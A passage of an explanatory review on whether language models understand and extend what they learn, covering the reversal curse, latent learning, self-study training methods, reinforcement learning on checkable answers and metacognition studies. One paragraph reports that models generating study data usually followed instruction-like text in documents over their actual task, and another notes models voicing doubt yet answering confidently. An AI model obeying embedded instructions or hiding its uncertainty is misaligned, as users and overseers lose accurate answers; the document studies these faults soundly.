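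These objections don't account for the whole result. A model that misclassifies more than a quarter of the examples of concepts it has just defined doesn't understand them robustly, even if some people would do no better. The claim that people never fail in this way is less well supported, because nobody measured how people do.

### Similar tests in 2026

The seven models are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have published the same test on 2026 models. Several related studies give a partial picture.

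*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared what models said about strategy with what they did, in a market where competing sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini, a post-trained model that does not reason at length before it answers, described the correct strategy about 30% of the time under most of the instructions it received. It carried the strategy out in only one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, carried it out more often. In the most favourable condition, it described the correct strategy in 26% of cases and carried it out in 26%, although these were not always the same cases. This is evidence of improvement between two small models from 2025, both of which still failed most of the time.

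Language models can have trouble even with definitions when they have to judge them instead of writing them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context. But they often failed to notice when part of a definition was missing, and they rejected some correct definitions because they inferred connections that didn't exist. The 94.2% in the Potemkin study may therefore overstate how well models know definitions, since a model can write a standard definition from memory without being able to say what would make it wrong.

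Puzzles made of coloured grids can test concepts without using definitions. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes ConceptARC, a collection that groups these puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "centre". Each concept has ten tasks, and every task uses it in a different way. The study also checked the rules behind models' answers, because a model can produce the right grid by following a rule that the puzzle's author didn't intend.

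*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gives results for newer open reasoning models. Qwen3.5-27B solved 66% of puzzles about properties and relations and 61% of those about actions. Qwen3-32B, an earlier and slightly larger model from the same family, solved 13% and 8%. Gemma4-31B solved 64% and 52%. Models have clearly got better at applying these concepts quickly, and size can't explain the difference between the two Qwen models. But even the better models are uneven. Gemma4-31B was right 80% of the time about centres but 61% of the time about whether shapes were filled, which is hardly a harder idea for a person. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their mistakes don't show what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would get wrong.

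*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study in the video game Minecraft, reports that the gap in applying knowledge is shrinking rapidly for stronger models. If the same is true outside Minecraft, the Potemkin failure rates describe a stage that models were already getting past.

The cause of this progress is harder to establish than the progress itself, because the newer models also went through reinforcement learning and can reason in writing before they answer. To find out what text alone contributes, researchers would have to give the same tasks to a current base model, with a few worked examples to show the kind of answer wanted. They would also have to probe its internal states, because Laubrock's base models often represented the right answer internally but gave the wrong one.

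## Extending what was learnt: unstated consequences and inconsistencies

A model could apply every concept correctly when asked and still never notice what its knowledge implies as a whole. In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, Wentworth imagines photographing small parts of a world map, such as the area around Rhode Island, then putting the photographs in a bag and forgetting the original. He thinks a person would assemble the photographs into one map, while a language model would leave them in the bag. The model might connect three or four to answer a question, but in his view it would never look at the whole and think of continental drift, or notice if the photographs contradicted each other and couldn't all fit on a single map.

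Wentworth says he thinks this in his more sceptical moods. His main evidence comes from mathematical proofs, where he has often seen a model define a symbol one way and later assume something incompatible with that definition. He accepts that larger models stay consistent over longer stretches, so the problem might shrink with size. But he says people can notice and fix an inconsistency without needing a brain three times as large, though he isn't confident about that.

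### Whether people join the pieces

Several readers replied that people also often fail to connect things they know. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours while believing both that a unit of food was worth about as much as a unit of industry and that 10% more food was worth about as much as 10% more industry. These beliefs conflicted because, at typical levels, 10% meant about five units of industry but only half a unit of food. A parent wrote that no amount of explaining could get young children to see that a corner piece of a jigsaw goes next to an edge piece until they were about three. This suggests that people may sometimes need a more developed brain to make such connections.

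Continental drift is also a demanding example. Millions of people looked at accurate maps without thinking of it, and breeders selected animals for centuries before Darwin and Wallace realised that something similar could happen in the wild. (Another reader did remember looking at a map as a child and wondering whether the continents had moved.)

One reply questioned comparing models with people, because people restart and rewind their conversations with models, which exposes mistakes that would go unnoticed in a single conversation with a person. If two people held the same debate 100 times and only one remembered the earlier rounds, the other would look shallow.

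These replies show that people's beliefs are less unified than Wentworth's picture suggests. But the game player did eventually find the contradiction without anyone asking about it, and could play differently afterwards. Herd, replying to Wentworth, tries to explain how people do this. He agrees that they don't connect their ideas automatically, but thinks they learn to by practising habits such as comparing a concept with their memories and other beliefs. Because these are habits, people hardly notice them and rarely describe them well in writing, so a model trained on text has little to imitate. Herd thinks some further training might easily add the missing skills, if it didn't interfere too much with what the model already knew.

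Another reader proposed shuffling together the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names, then asking a model to separate the proofs. This would test whether a model can connect related statements on request, but a model that passed might still never do so without being asked.

### The reversal curse

A language model can miss consequences so close to what it has learnt that it seems odd to call them separate discoveries. Suppose a model's training text says "Plato taught Aristotle" and nothing else about the two men. The model can then answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but will often fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" Berglund and colleagues reported such failures in 2024 and called this the reversal curse.

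The failure is less surprising given how models learn. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught", but does little to make "Plato" more probable after "Who taught Aristotle?" Real models can answer both who taught Aristotle and whom Plato taught, because many books state the fact in both directions. The curse affects facts that the training text states in only one direction.

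If the sentence about Plato is in the prompt, the same model can answer either question. It can therefore make the inference, but doesn't when the fact is stored only in its weights.

### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure of latent learning, which means learning something that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful in a later one. Psychologists introduced the term to describe rats in mazes. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water it passed, but when it was hungry later, it ran straight to the food, which showed that it had already learnt where the food was.

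To see whether networks do the same, Lampinen and colleagues trained their own from scratch, so they knew exactly what each network had encountered. In one task, a network learnt 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The training documents contained every codebook's full list of replacements and messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the list but never in the messages. The network could recite the replacements for those symbols, and could use them when the list was in its input. Without the list in its input, it scored close to zero at encoding messages made up of those symbols.

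Another task used invented facts similar to the one about Plato. The network learnt 20,000 of them in one direction and 19,800 of their reversals, so it had plenty of evidence that such facts can be reversed. It still scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of its training.

Learning by trial and feedback didn't remove the problem. In a third task, an agent was trained by reinforcement learning to find objects in mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals during training. The agent passed the other five many times and couldn't simply ignore them, because its training also required it to reconstruct what it saw. Yet the agent did much worse when one of those five became the goal than it did with the familiar goals. This was active learning, since the agent influenced its own evidence by choosing where to go, but its rewards had concerned only the 15 training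 goals.

The fourth task, which used more natural sentences, gave a better result. Networks could often infer a missing fact about something if similar things had the same property. For example, a network that has learnt to associate eagles with birds and birds with wings may correctly answer that eagles have wings without having read it. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced these associations, performance dropped. In an earlier study, models were trained on separate documents stating that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Latent's AI, the models sometimes answered in German, which associations may also explain. Models can therefore infer some unstated consequences of what they learnt in training, though Lampinen and colleagues note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

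#### Bringing the experience back

Since the networks could use information in their input, Lampinen and colleagues gave them a relevant document or episode from their training before each problem, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. The networks then did very well on the codebook and reversal problems they had previously failed. They improved in the mazes but remained far from perfect, perhaps because finding a route takes many correct steps. Neither extra training data nor retrieving only irrelevant documents produced the same gain.

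The networks also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When the training documents no longer paired any fact with its reversal, the network with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. This fits Herd's view that joining ideas takes practice.

But the researchers made sure that a useful document was always among those retrieved. A real system would have to find it among everything it had ever read, and people also often fail to recall the right thing at the right moment. Retrieval also starts only once there is a problem to solve. If nobody asks who taught Aristotle, nothing prompts the system to retrieve the sentence about Plato. If two of its documents contradict each other, it will detect this only if both end up in the input together.

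### A verb without a meaning

Grammar can also test whether a learner extends what it knows. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked". The training sentences were all active, like "The egg has always blorked the tomato", but the test included passive ones, like "The tomato has always been blorked by the egg". A learner that understood how the verb works should know that the egg still does the blorking.

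In the first experiment, the things that blorked were all white (an egg, a sheep, a pearl, milk) and the things they blorked were all red (a tomato, a lobster, a ruby, blood). No English verb works like this, so the meaning was hard to guess. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which made the verb a little like "house" or "shelter". Forty people took part in each experiment, dragging nouns into gaps in sentences. They did about as well with passive sentences as with active ones. Those who thought they had worked out what "blorked" meant did not do reliably better than the rest.

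The models had all learnt to predict text before Wilson and Frank trained them further on sentences containing the verb. In both experiments, every model did worse with the passive. In a third experiment, run only on the models, people blorked drinks, so the verb could mean something like "drink" or "sip". BERT did equally well with both kinds of sentence and Llama 3.2 1B did better with the passive, but GPT-2 and Pythia still did worse with it. Some models could apparently extend the new verb by treating it like one they had already learnt, much as associations helped Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

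Wilson and Frank chose the models' training settings by how well they worked on passive sentences, which should have helped the models. But the comparison with people is imperfect because the models learnt the verb through changes to their weights, whereas people could keep the sentences in mind and think about them. Given the difference that Lampinen and colleagues found, the same models might have done better with the training sentences in the prompt. The largest had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the study is also weak evidence about current commercial models. Nor can failures by a handful of small models establish that part of the human ability is innate, as Wilson and Frank suggest it may be.

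### Adding study to training

If a model doesn't work out a document's consequences while learning to predict it, developers can have a model write some of them down and then train on the result. This adds something like active study to ordinary training, so it is close to the experiment needed to test Herd's claim.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, describe a method with two steps before training:

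1. A model reads a document and suggests ways to study it. For an article on the platypus, it might suggest a timeline of the dispute over the eggs, or a comparison with other mammals.
2. The model applies each suggestion to the document separately, which produces many new texts about the same material.

The researchers then train a model on these texts. In one version, the model first imagines questions for a trivia competition and suggests ways to memorise that kind of information.

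Lin and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, using Wikipedia articles and companies' financial documents. They compared it with repeating the documents, paraphrasing them, and turning them into questions and answers. Each method that generated new text produced roughly 4 billion words. The model had to answer from memory in every row of the table except the last.

| What the model received | Correct on Wikipedia questions | Correct on finance questions |
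|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7% | 6% |
| Training on repeated documents | 16% | 10% |
| Training on paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Training on questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading, general version | 63% | 27% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66% | 25% |
| No extra training, but the document in the prompt | 66% | 44% |

On the Wikipedia questions, a model trained with Active Reading did as well as an untrained model that was given the right article. This large gain mainly shows better memory, because the questions ask for obscure facts stated in the articles. On the finance questions, some of which require reasoning, the model still did much better when it was given the document.

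Lin and colleagues also applied the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model correctly answered 23.5% of a set of hard factual questions, compared with 7.3% before and 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. But its score fell from 54% to 49% on school mathematics problems and from 48% to 39% on programming problems.

### Testing or more varied text

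Active Reading has no step in which the model checks whether the text it generates is true or consistent with its other knowledge, though the name suggests that the model tests its understanding. Any mistakes in the text become training data, whereas a student explaining a textbook to themselves might catch a mistake when a later sentence contradicted it.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether Active Reading works because its texts include more of the answers. On a sample of 100 questions, the texts from the question-and-answer method included slightly more, although that method taught the model less. The Active Reading texts varied more in wording, and Lin and colleagues think this explains the advantage. That is plausible, because a fact that appears in many forms is easier to reach from an unfamiliar question. A text that states the fact about Plato in both directions would remove the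 reversal problem without anyone having tested anything. But Lin and colleagues did not train a model on equally varied text produced without study strategies, so they haven't shown that variety is enough.

How much a model learns may depend on which model wrote the texts it learns from. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% after learning from texts written by a model of its own size, and 62% after learning from texts written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model should have written better texts, so this result resembles those of the antenna experiments, in which people often learnt less from examples that someone else had chosen. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more from text close to what it already understands. The difference is small, though, and they leave the explanation to later work.

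#### A method that includes a check

*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) does check what the model generates before training on it. The method selects passages whose words the model predicts poorly. The model then writes questions and answers about the background, the proposed mechanism and the implications, and checks each answer against what it has already learnt. Answers that pass are added to the training data, and the model is supposed to learn more strongly from a passage's answers when more of them pass. This small, single-author preprint tested the method on 60 short passages about science: 20 describing things the model had already learnt, 20 describing real discoveries made after its training, and 20 describing plausible falsehoods.

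This is much closer to what the person wondering about the platypus did, but the check hardly distinguished true passages from false ones. The model passed every answer for 14 of the 20 true passages (70%) and for 13 of the 19 false ones it could fairly judge (68%). It could also be very inconsistent, with one passage passing one question out of two in one run and all 18 in another. Choi thinks the model often gave plausible answers from its general knowledge without really testing the claims in the passage.

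The training taught the model a little. On 21 questions about the new discoveries, its accuracy rose from 26.9% to 31.1%, compared with 29.3% after ordinary training on the passages. The most striking improvement, from 6% to 54%, was on a single question about graphene, and the model got significantly worse on three others. Giving more weight to passages that had passed more checks made no difference to the results.

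Choi concludes that the question-and-answer format produced the benefit. However, both versions left out the answers that had failed the check, so the experiment did not completely isolate the format. That would have required a third version trained on unchecked answers. Still, the check probably contributed little, because it passed false passages almost as often as true ones. The experiment therefore gives no real support to the idea that testing helped, but it is also a poor test of that idea, because the model was so bad at testing.

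#### What models choose to ask about

A self-studying model also has to choose good questions. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) traced thousands of generated questions back to the passages that answered them. Early questions covered most of each document, but later ones kept returning to the same places. Many passages received either no questions or at least five of the same type. Asking the models for different kinds of question, such as summaries or practical uses, increased coverage, but the different kinds still tended to be about the same parts of the text.

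A passage's appearance could matter as much as its content. When the researchers placed a banner above an unremarkable paragraph calling it the most important in the excerpt, the share of questions about it rose from 25% to 36%. They also scattered a meaningless fragment of web-page code through the documents, which a person studying the same pages would presumably have skipped. Across six models, between 53% and 85% of the questions were then about the fragment, depending on the collection of documents.

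Telling the model to ask four different questions at once helped somewhat. Assigning it a sentence to ask about helped more, bringing the share down to between 17% and 53%. But this method works by choosing for the model which sentence to ask about, and it can miss connections between distant sentences, which are the ones Wentworth worries about.

Answering also went wrong when a document contained something that looked like an instruction. The models usually followed it instead of answering the question, and the distorted answer would then have become training data. Filtering out such passages beforehand reduced this from 88% of cases to 13%.

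Alimaskina and colleagues mostly studied the questions and answers, so they don't show how much these faults would harm a model trained on that data. Active Reading may also suffer less, since its texts are more varied. But their results fit Lin and colleagues' finding that training on more and more generated questions and answers eventually stopped helping. One would expect this if the later questions mostly repeated the earlier ones.

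### Choosing what to compare

All these methods process one document, or part of one, at a time. Finding that two distant ideas conflict, or together imply something new, requires comparing them, and the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of ideas. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 facts, and more than 166 million combinations if a discovery needs three. Lin and colleagues' 6 million articles would make about 18 trillion pairs, so writing even one token about each pair would produce 18 times as much text as they generated.

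No learner can compare everything, so it matters a great deal which comparisons it tries. The person in the platypus example checked the animal's supposed size against only one thing they knew, which was that they had never heard of such a creature. Sometimes the material narrows the search. One reader suggested that a model writing a proof could keep a list of what each symbol means and check every new line against it. Each line then needs comparing only with the definitions of the symbols it uses. But making such a list depends on knowing in advance what might go wrong, and nobody told the first person to suspect continental drift which facts to compare.

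According to another of Wentworth's readers, the writer Gwern has suggested that future models might "dream", using their idle time to look for connections between separate parts of their training data. This addresses the lack of prompting, since the model would search without waiting for a question. The reader thought that until someone tries this, nobody can say that language models are incapable of new ideas. The reader also wondered whether people would recognise a new idea from a model or dismiss it as a mistake.

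The model itself would face a similar difficulty. Suppose that one pair of facts in 10,000 leads to something worth knowing. Then 499,500 pairs would yield about 50 good ideas. Autolearn's check passed 70% of true passages and 68% of false ones. A check no better than that would keep about 35 of the good ideas, along with some 340,000 worthless ones. Idle searching would therefore need either a much more accurate check or a much better way to choose which pairs to examine, and the model would then have to store what it found in a form that lasted beyond the search.

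## Checking and correcting ideas while reasoning

Reasoning models already check some of their work as they solve a problem. They may repeat a calculation, flag a result as impossible, or try another method. This checking is closer to what the person wondering about the platypus did than anything in pretraining is. Developers encourage it mainly by scoring the model's final answers.

### Learning from scored attempts

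Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two of them reach the right answer. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from every score, which leaves 0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then changes the model's weights to make each correct attempt more probable, in proportion to 0.75, and each wrong one less probable, in proportion to 0.25.

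Subtracting the average gives rare successes more weight. If one attempt in eight is right, the program reinforces it by 0.875, but if seven are right, it reinforces each by 0.125. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The score applies to a whole attempt, so a correct answer makes both the useful checks and the pointless remarks in that attempt more probable. Over thousands of problems, habits that help more often than they hurt should become more common. This can happen with checking even though the scoring program can't detect checks and nobody has shown the model when to make them.

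This learning is active, since the feedback depends on the model's attempts, but the attempts are only samples of what the model is likely to write, whereas the person looking for the antenna boundary chose size 300 because either result would rule out half the range. If none of the eight attempts uses a certain method, the model learns nothing about that method. Because the model writes each attempt without seeing the other seven, it may make the same mistake eight times. It also doesn't choose the problem. Within an attempt it can choose what to check, but unless it can act on an environment, it can only check its ideas against what it already knows and what the problem states.

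### What a base model can do in many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or selects ones that the base model already has. If it only selects them, the base model learned the abilities passively from text, and trial and feedback made the model use them more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This method can detect abilities that a single attempt would miss, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

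The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one collection of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version in 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised a model's success rate on first attempts at its training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, although the models they started from in those tests had already had some post-training.

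A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that a base model rarely solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

They also found that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions to the two competition problems they examined. Two problems are too few to establish that reinforcement learning never produces reasoning that the base model would be unlikely to write.

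A model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. In this comparison, imitation, the passive method, extended what a model could do, unlike the active method. But R1 had itself learnt partly by trial and error.

Reinforcement learning may provide consistency that robust understanding requires, even if it only selects among solutions that were already possible after pretraining. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts doesn't understand it robustly, and a user who can't check the answers can't tell which one is right. A model that solves it 80 times in 100 is much more consistent.

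### Problems gained and problems lost

The number of problems a model can solve may fall even while it learns to solve new ones, because it can lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues, therefore tracked individual problems. It retested those that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts as training went on. Some became solvable, including some from a benchmark that was not part of the training, but losses on other problems increasingly cancelled out these gains. When the researchers limited training to a group of very hard problems, the trained model could solve more problems on difficult benchmarks than the base model could.

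A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 1 in 500 per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and it may succeed in the next 256 without further training. Some of the abilities that seem new after training could therefore be ones the base model already had but rarely showed. The rise in the total is stronger evidence of new abilities, because luck should help the base model and the trained model equally.

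The losses may also be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that preserves a model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. The method did better mostly because the model could still solve those problems after training, though the experiments covered only one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks. If this holds more widely, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is caused by particular training methods and can be avoided when a model learns from its own attempts.

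### Teaching a model two methods

Researchers can't easily tell whether a method is new to a model when nobody knows everything in its training data. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem by choosing which methods their model would learn. They used a post-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on arithmetic modulo 11, replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums.

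Some problems required finding the result of several steps from a starting number, while others required finding the starting number from the result. For example, which number becomes 3 if you add 3 and then add 1? The easiest way to solve this is to work backwards. Taking 1 from 3 leaves 2, and taking 3 from 2 leaves −1, which wraps round to 10.

One version of the model learnt from examples that always worked forwards, another from examples that always worked backwards, and another from a mixture. All of them then solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps produced much larger differences:

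| Methods in the examples | Correct on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

At first, the model that could use both methods chose between them at random. It learnt to work forwards when the problem gave the starting number and backwards when it gave the result. Its score depended only on whether the final answer was right, so it learnt from its own attempts which method suited which problem. Choosing a method to suit the problem is a simple form of metacognition.

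The other two versions never discovered the method that was missing from their examples. They got better at the one they had, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that this happened only if the new problems were harder than the earlier ones. The experiment used a small model, a narrow task and fairly short training, so it can't show that reinforcement learning never invents a method. But it is good evidence that the result of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model learnt beforehand by imitation.

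### Combining skills

Combining existing skills can produce a new ability. Someone who can double the letters of a word and reverse a word can turn "cat" into "ttaacc", though they may need practice to do both without a mistake. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite experiments by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills. Krishnamurthy's group saw their own model get better at chaining difficult steps too, but they count this as improving an existing method.

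*Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that a model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. A correct final answer is therefore also evidence that the first answer was right, so one score gives the training program information about both. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems separately. They also improved on ordinary tests. The models extended a skill beyond the combinations they had practised, which is much of what functional understanding requires. However, the researchers, not the models, decided what to combine.

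Long problems make it harder to distinguish selecting an ability from creating one. A base model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time would complete the proof about once in 37,600 attempts. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 99%, it would succeed 37% of the time. The model would have learnt no new kind of step, but it could now do something that the base model couldn't do in practice. Under Yue and colleagues' test, this would count as selection if the base model were given enough attempts, and as creation if it were given only 256.

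The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model's existing methods more reliable, helps it choose among them to suit the problem, and can extend them to longer combinations. There is much less evidence that it produces methods with no basis in the earlier training. Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and companies may get different results with far more training.

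### Comparing models with people who think aloud

These studies count right answers, but a model can reach a right answer without checking anything. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning itself. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from psychology, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards, checking a step, and assessing one's own knowledge, and looked for them in 192,212 written records of reasoning from 18 models.

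The comparison with people used 30 problems that needed no special knowledge. Ten were mathematical or logical stories with a definite answer. Ten described a situation, such as a friendship in which one person takes days to answer messages, and asked what was wrong and how to fix it. The last ten were open-ended cases with several points of view. Online participants solved the problems while thinking aloud, which produced 1,346 usable records from 236 people. Fifteen of the models solved each problem once. Several of these had learnt to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while others, such as Olmo 3, had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

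GPT-4.1 then marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 if it was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Li and colleagues had developed its instructions using records that two people had scored. They also adjusted the scores for length, because the models wrote more than the people said.

After the adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' records than in the people's, including checking a step, judging overall progress and going back to correct something. People more often considered their own circumstances and assessed their own knowledge or ability.

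A clearer difference appears when the records are divided into those that led to correct answers and those that didn't:

| Element (average score, from 0 to 2) | People, correct | People, wrong | Models, correct | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a particular step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging whether the approach is working | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge or ability | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
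| Staying logically coherent | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

People tended to become less coherent when they went wrong, and some said that they weren't good at that kind of problem. Models that went wrong checked much less than usual but remained almost as coherent, so a reader would find it harder to notice that they were failing. The figures don't show that more checking would have corrected the wrong answers, since a model may fail most often on problems that are also hard to check.

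As the problems became more open-ended, people assessed their own knowledge more and kept checking about as much as before, while models did less of both. Li and colleagues say that the models' monitoring follows verifiability, meaning that models monitor themselves much less when an answer can't be worked out again. If models had learnt to check from training on problems with checkable answers, we would expect this pattern, but the study compared finished models and did not test where the habit came from.

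Spoken and written reasoning are both imperfect records, because people leave out steps they have practised often and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The people's reasoning also shouldn't be treated as an example of success, since GPT-4.1 judged only 38% of their answers to be at least as good as a reference answer.

#### When guidance helped

Li and colleagues also tested whether models do better when told how to organise their reasoning. For each kind of problem, they identified which elements of reasoning, in which order, were associated with success. Successful reasoning usually began by picking out what mattered in the problem, whereas models most often started solving it immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each successful pattern into instructions, which the researchers placed before the problem. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify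 the conflicting values, think of possible resolutions, and work out the consequences of each.

With guidance, the five strongest models improved from 59.0% to 64.3% on average. They gained 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 on open-ended problems as a whole. The five in the middle hardly changed, and the five weakest lost 3.6 points. One model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 13.1 points. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding, and that the distraction hurt the weaker models more than the plan helped them.

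This suggests that capable models have useful skills that they don't apply without a reminder. However, dilemmas have no agreed answer, so GPT-4.1 compared the models' responses with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The large gain on dilemmas may therefore be partly due to the instructions making the responses more like Claude's.

### Why models might not check without a reminder

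One explanation is Herd's reply to Wentworth that people seldom notice or write down their habits of thought. In 2026 he gave examples of these metacognitive skills, such as recalling provisional conclusions before changing the subject, or working out how important a conclusion is before accepting it. He also argued that every sentence in a model's training text gives evidence about grammar, while fewer passages show how someone reasoned, and fewer still show how they decided what to think about next. A model that learns from text should therefore acquire metacognitive skills last and least well. If reinforcement learning mostly selects existing skills, it won't easily supply the missing ones.

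Herd's main evidence was an earlier version of Li and colleagues' study. The later version, which has many more human records, supports part of his view, since models leave out useful steps and monitor themselves less on open-ended problems. But they check calculations more than people do, so they can't lack metacognitive skills in general. The think-aloud method is also badly suited to testing his hypothesis, because people wouldn't mention using the skills he considers most important.

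A competing explanation is that training encourages checking mainly in mathematics and programming. Developers score answers in these fields because they are easy to verify, and checking helps a model score well. An essay on a dilemma has no such score. If the problem is that text contains few examples, a base model's reasoning should contain little checking of any kind. If the scoring is responsible, reinforcement learning should increase checking mainly on problems like those it scores. Li and colleagues suggest using their method on copies of a model saved at different stages of training, which could test both predictions.

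#### Signals that models don't act on

A model's internal states may indicate that it is about to make a mistake. Herd cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained simple classifiers to predict from a reasoning model's internal states whether its answers were correct. A separate program could use these predictions to stop the reasoning early without reducing accuracy. The classifiers worked less well on subjects they weren't trained on, so they had not found a general signal of correctness.

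*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap for unsolvable problems. Reasoning models' internal states indicated whether a problem could be solved, but their answers often failed to identify the problems that couldn't be. The base models Laubrock tested also internally represented the truth of statements that they classified incorrectly.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily improve such signals. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that it made models more accurate by changing what they wrote, and didn't change how they represented arithmetic errors.

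These findings narrow Herd's hypothesis. Models seem to pick up some information about their own mistakes, so they may lack only the habit of acting on it. People, too, can feel a doubt and carry on. This matters for training, because connecting an existing signal to a useful response should be easier than creating the signal. But a classifier can find information in a model that the model cannot use. In the Othello studies, researchers had to alter a network's internal activity to show that its representation of the board affected its moves. Similar experiments would have to show that strengthening a model's error signal makes it stop and check.

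### Knowing when not to answer

Herd's process of finding gaps includes recognising that a question has no answer or leaves out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 20 collections of questions, including some with unknown answers, false assumptions or too little information. A good response to these would decline to give a definite answer.

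None of the 20 models tested could do this reliably, and larger models were hardly better. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Performance fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had practised reasoning in. According to Herd, some models expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a confident answer.

The scoring rule may explain much of this. If seven of eight responses to a problem express uncertainty and one is a lucky guess, the average score is 0.125, so the program reinforces the guess by 0.875 and discourages each of the others by 0.125. If every training problem has an answer, a response that only expresses uncertainty always scores zero.

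Developers can change the scoring rule, for example by giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an admission of doubt. Answering then has a higher expected score than admitting doubt only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Developers can also include problems that have no answer and reward the model for recognising them. Either change would reward the model for using whatever information it has about its own mistakes. Later training may have discouraged a skill the model already had, so its failure to admit doubt when it should is weak evidence that learning from text can't teach metacognition.

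It also means that the results may not hold for newer models. Kirichenko and colleagues published them in June 2025, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose developers may have scored caution differently. To find out whether a newer model has learnt to recognise gaps or has only become more reluctant to answer, researchers would have to pair each unanswerable question with an almost identical one that includes the missing information.

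## Choosing questions and experiments in unfamiliar settings

When a model recognises that it needs information that is in neither its weights nor its input, it has to ask someone or run an experiment. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learnt from recordings alone how to experiment, but the systems it investigated closely resembled the recorded ones. In an unfamiliar setting, a model may have to work out for itself what there is to test.

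### What makes a question informative

Suppose a fault in a machine has eight possible causes, all equally likely, and a mechanic can ask yes-or-no questions about them. A question that splits the causes evenly leaves four, whatever the answer, so three such questions always identify the cause. A question about a single cause identifies the cause one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven, so the average number left is 6.25. A mechanic who asked about one cause at a time would need about 4.4 questions on average, and sometimes seven.

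In information theory, a question whose answer is yes with probability *p* yields an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. The question that splits the causes evenly yields 1 bit, compared with 0.54 for the question about a single cause.

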